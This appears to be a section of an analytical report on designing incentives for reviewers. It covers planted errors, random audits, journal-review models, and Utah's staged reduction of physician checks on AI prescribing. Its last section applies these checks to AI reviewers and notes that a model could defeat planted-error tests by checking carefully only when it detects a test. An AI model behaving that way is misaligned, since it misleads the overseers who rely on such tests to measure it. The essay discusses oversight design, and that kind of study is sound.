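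Planted errors also expose reviewers who sign files without reading them. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, a reviewer who signs 50 files unread has a 92% chance of missing at least one. If there are only real errors, in one file in 1,000, that chance is 5%, and the organisation may never discover the miss.

Yin and colleagues worked out a payment scheme of this kind for people who check an AI's answers. With probability *ρ*, the organisation makes the AI's answer wrong on purpose, and it pays a bonus *b* if the checker corrects it. Let *e* be the checker's effort, *q*(*e*) the chance of correcting an error and *c*(*e*) the burden of the effort. A checker who values every extra dollar equally chooses the effort at which

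*ρ* × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

The AI's own error rate does not appear in this condition, so inducing effort no longer becomes more expensive as the AI improves. For example, suppose *q*(*e*) = *e*, *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, and one file in ten contains a planted error. To have a checker correct 80% of errors, the organisation has to offer a bonus of 8. The bonus averages 0.64 per file, twice the burden of the effort, whether the AI is wrong in 1% of files or 0.001%.

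Yin and colleagues combined the scheme with a method for choosing which items people should label. The combination needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to reach the same statistical precision on a survey dataset, and about 70% less on a protein dataset. The checkers in these tests followed the assumed formulas, so the tests did not measure how real people would respond.

Realistic planted errors take work to make, and reviewers spend time on files whose answers the organisation already knows. If reviewers can recognise the planted errors, they can collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing newly made errors with real AI mistakes that people have already corrected. The organisation also has to make sure that no planted error stays in the finished work.

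Another problem is that a safety panel reviews few documents. If it reviews four assessments a year, planting an error in one out of 20 would mean one planted error every five years. The head could plant errors in every assessment, but would need to vary the number, because reviewers might otherwise stop reading once they had found as many as usual.

### Audits and the promise to carry them out

Holmström (1979) called monitoring the natural remedy for hidden effort, but noted that observing everything is generally impossible or too expensive. Random audits require much less observation. Suppose the head investigates a fraction *a* of reviews, and a reviewer caught signing without reading loses *F*. Reading is worthwhile for the reviewer if *aF* is at least *c*, the effort of reading. If reading takes 50 hours and one review in ten is audited, the penalty must be equivalent to at least 500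 hours of work.

The audit has to check whether the person read the file, perhaps by examining their notes or asking them questions about the argument. If it checks only whether the file is correct, it runs into the incentive collapse described earlier, because nearly all unread files are correct too.

A larger penalty lets the head audit less often, but it may not improve the reviewing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between an AI model that may misbehave and an auditor who bears a cost for each inspection. Stronger penalties deter the model from misbehaving, so there is less for the auditor to find and the auditor has less reason to inspect.

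A larger penalty can also fail to make reviewers on a panel read more files. Suppose an audit takes the panel's head ten hours, and catching a reviewer who signed a file without reading it is worth 200 hours to the head. A head who decides case by case will audit only if reviewers sign at least 5% of files unread. In equilibrium, reviewers sign 5% of files unread and the head audits 10%. If the penalty doubles from 500 to 1,000 hours, the head audits only 5%, and reviewers still sign 5% of files unread.

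A head who commits in advance to auditing slightly more than 10%, with the original penalty, gets every file read with about the same number of audits. This promise is hard to keep because audits that never find anything look like a waste of time. Reviewers who expect the head to stop auditing will stop reading. It helps if the head publishes the rate, draws the files by lottery after the reviewers have signed, and has someone else do the audits. In the earlier threshold game, a head who would supply a missing check made the reviewers less careful, whereas an audit with a penalty makes each reviewer answer for their own work.

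### Two models of journal review

Academic journals face a version of this problem because reviewers can now have AI write a plausible report on a paper they haven't read. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models potential reviewers who can decline an invitation, read the paper, or submit an AI-written report. In the main numerical example, accepting an invitation lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.08, and a convincing report raises it by 0.25. An AI-written report earns that 0.25 multiplied by the AI's capability, which ranges from zero to one. Once capability passes 0.32, everyone accepts invitations, but the share of reports based on real reading drops from 100% to 12.5%.

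Before that point, the editor in Hakobyan's model should accept fewer papers. After it, the editor should screen for AI-written reports and accept more papers. Screening makes the remaining reports more informative, which gives authors more to gain from competing to polish their papers. Hakobyan requires that any reform leave authors no worse off, so the editor compensates them with a higher acceptance rate. The editor is still worse off than before AI. Hakobyan notes that a full recovery would take measures outside the model, such as paying reviewers.

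Screening doesn't make anyone read more in this model, because reviewers choose their effort as though it did not exist. The editor just discards some of the fake reports later. If one report in eight is real and the editor catches half the fakes, only 22% of the remaining reports are real. Announcing the screening beforehand could deter fake reports. According to Hakobyan's payoff formula, with AI capability at 0.5 and a penalty of 0.05 for anyone caught, a known detection rate above 26% would make submitting a fake report less attractive than declining to review. Only people prepared to read would then accept. Hakobyan does not pursue this possibility because journals screen reports after reviewers have submitted them.

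Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, study how authors and reviewers influence each other over time. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and superficial signs of quality. Each group gradually adopts whatever pays better. If *y* is the share of superficial reviews, an author's gain from acceptance-oriented work is

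*α* + *βy*.

In the numerical example, *α* is −0.1 and *β* is 0.4, so authors prefer such work once more than 25% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers prefer superficial assessment once more than half of authors produce such work, because it adds to the reviewers' workload. The community can settle into either careful or superficial habits. If it settles into superficial ones, it publishes just as many papers, but their scientific value is 40% lower.

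Now suppose that an outside body carefully assesses a fraction *a* of submissions and decides their fate. Even if all the ordinary reviews are superficial, they decide only 1 − *a* of cases. Authors return to exploratory research if *α* + *β*(1 − *a*) is below zero, which requires

*a* > 1 + *α*/*β*.

With these numbers, the threshold is 75%. It is much higher than the 10% in the panel example because this audit has no consequences for a careless reviewer. The audit replaces the reviewer's verdict and works by changing what authors submit.

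A reward for careful reviewing also works if it exceeds 0.2, and it can be temporary. When Liu and colleagues started with 80% of both groups following the worse practice, a reward of 0.3 for 43 units of model time was enough for better habits to persist after it ended. If the reward ended sooner, the old habits returned. Liu and colleagues chose all these values for illustration, so real journals might have very different thresholds.

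### A published schedule for fewer human checks

In October 2026, Utah began allowing an AI system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe certain acne creams and gels. The state's agreement with the company reduces physician review in stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For the next 400 patients, the AI prescribes without waiting for approval, and a physician reviews those prescriptions weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions monthly.

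Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) specifies that two physicians review every prescription in the first phase. If each patient gets one prescription, the first 1,000 patients would need about 650 physician reviews, and each later thousand about 100. Nolla can enter the next phase only if physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI has missed no "hard stops" (cases where the patient does not qualify for the drug). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* notes that the company must also report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours.

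This schedule makes each reduction in checking depend on evidence, but the first 100 patients provide little evidence. A system that missed a hard stop in one patient out of 100 would have a 37% chance of getting through the first phase without a miss, and a chance below 1% of getting through all 500 patients. Sampling is also slow to reveal a later decline. If the AI treated 200 patients a month and began making a serious error with one in 100, the monthly sample of 20 would include such an error about once every five months.

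Another weakness of the 95% rule is that careless reviewing would help the company reach the next phase, since a physician who approved everything unread would agree with the AI every time. Planting some wrong prescriptions among those under review would expose careless reviewing. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews, which may also help.

An earlier Utah pilot tests a system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions, and its results suggest that physicians don't simply approve everything. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a similar schedule, in which physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals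 the AI recommended and wanted more information about the other 9%. That rate would have kept the system under full review by Nolla's 95% standard.

### What still works on an automated reviewer

For language models, rewards during training can take the place of payments. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model to write programs and another to check them, adjusting both models' rewards during training. They avoided fixed rewards because their theory predicts no stable outcome under them, since the checker has less reason to check as the programmer improves, and the programmer then has less reason to be careful. The method reduced false answers in programming tasks by 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. On a separate programming benchmark, it reduced them by 32% compared with training on a fixed reward. These results come from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and from programming,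 where a computer can test whether a program works. Nobody has an equally reliable way to score reviews of a safety assessment.

Planted errors are easier to use on models than on people. The head can test a model on thousands of them before giving it the job, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. The head doesn't need to offer a bonus, because the test is only for measuring how many errors the model misses and deciding whether to use it. The test doesn't work if the model can tell planted errors from real work and checks carefully only when it detects a test.

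Audits of effort also become easy, because software can record every page a model opens. This record can be used to catch a model that looked up nothing, as in Lijo's experiment, but not one that opened the right page and missed the error. An organisation can also set the audit rate in its software so that busy staff can't skip audits, although whoever controls the software can still change the rate.

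Hiding other reviewers' verdicts from a model only requires leaving them out of its instructions. This stops one copy from deferring to another, but copies still share blind spots. A second copy would therefore add little by reading the same pages, so dividing a document among copies loses less than dividing it among people.

Naming one model as the responsible reviewer will help only if its effort depends on who else is checking. Fines still work on the people and companies behind the model. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) examines who should pay when someone relies on an AI's advice and a third party is harmed. If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, making them pay for all of the damage is best. Users will pay less for an AI that exposes them to more liability, so its maker has reason to make it accurate.

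Users who overestimate the AI put in too little effort of their own, and the maker can profit from their mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Making the maker pay part of the damages can improve the AI and, under some conditions, lead users to take more care. Oytana and Obidzinski rule out a negligence standard for users because a court can't observe how hard someone thought about the AI's advice. A record of which pages a human reviewer opened would give a court some evidence, but the circuit-board experiment showed that people can look at everything and still be less attentive.
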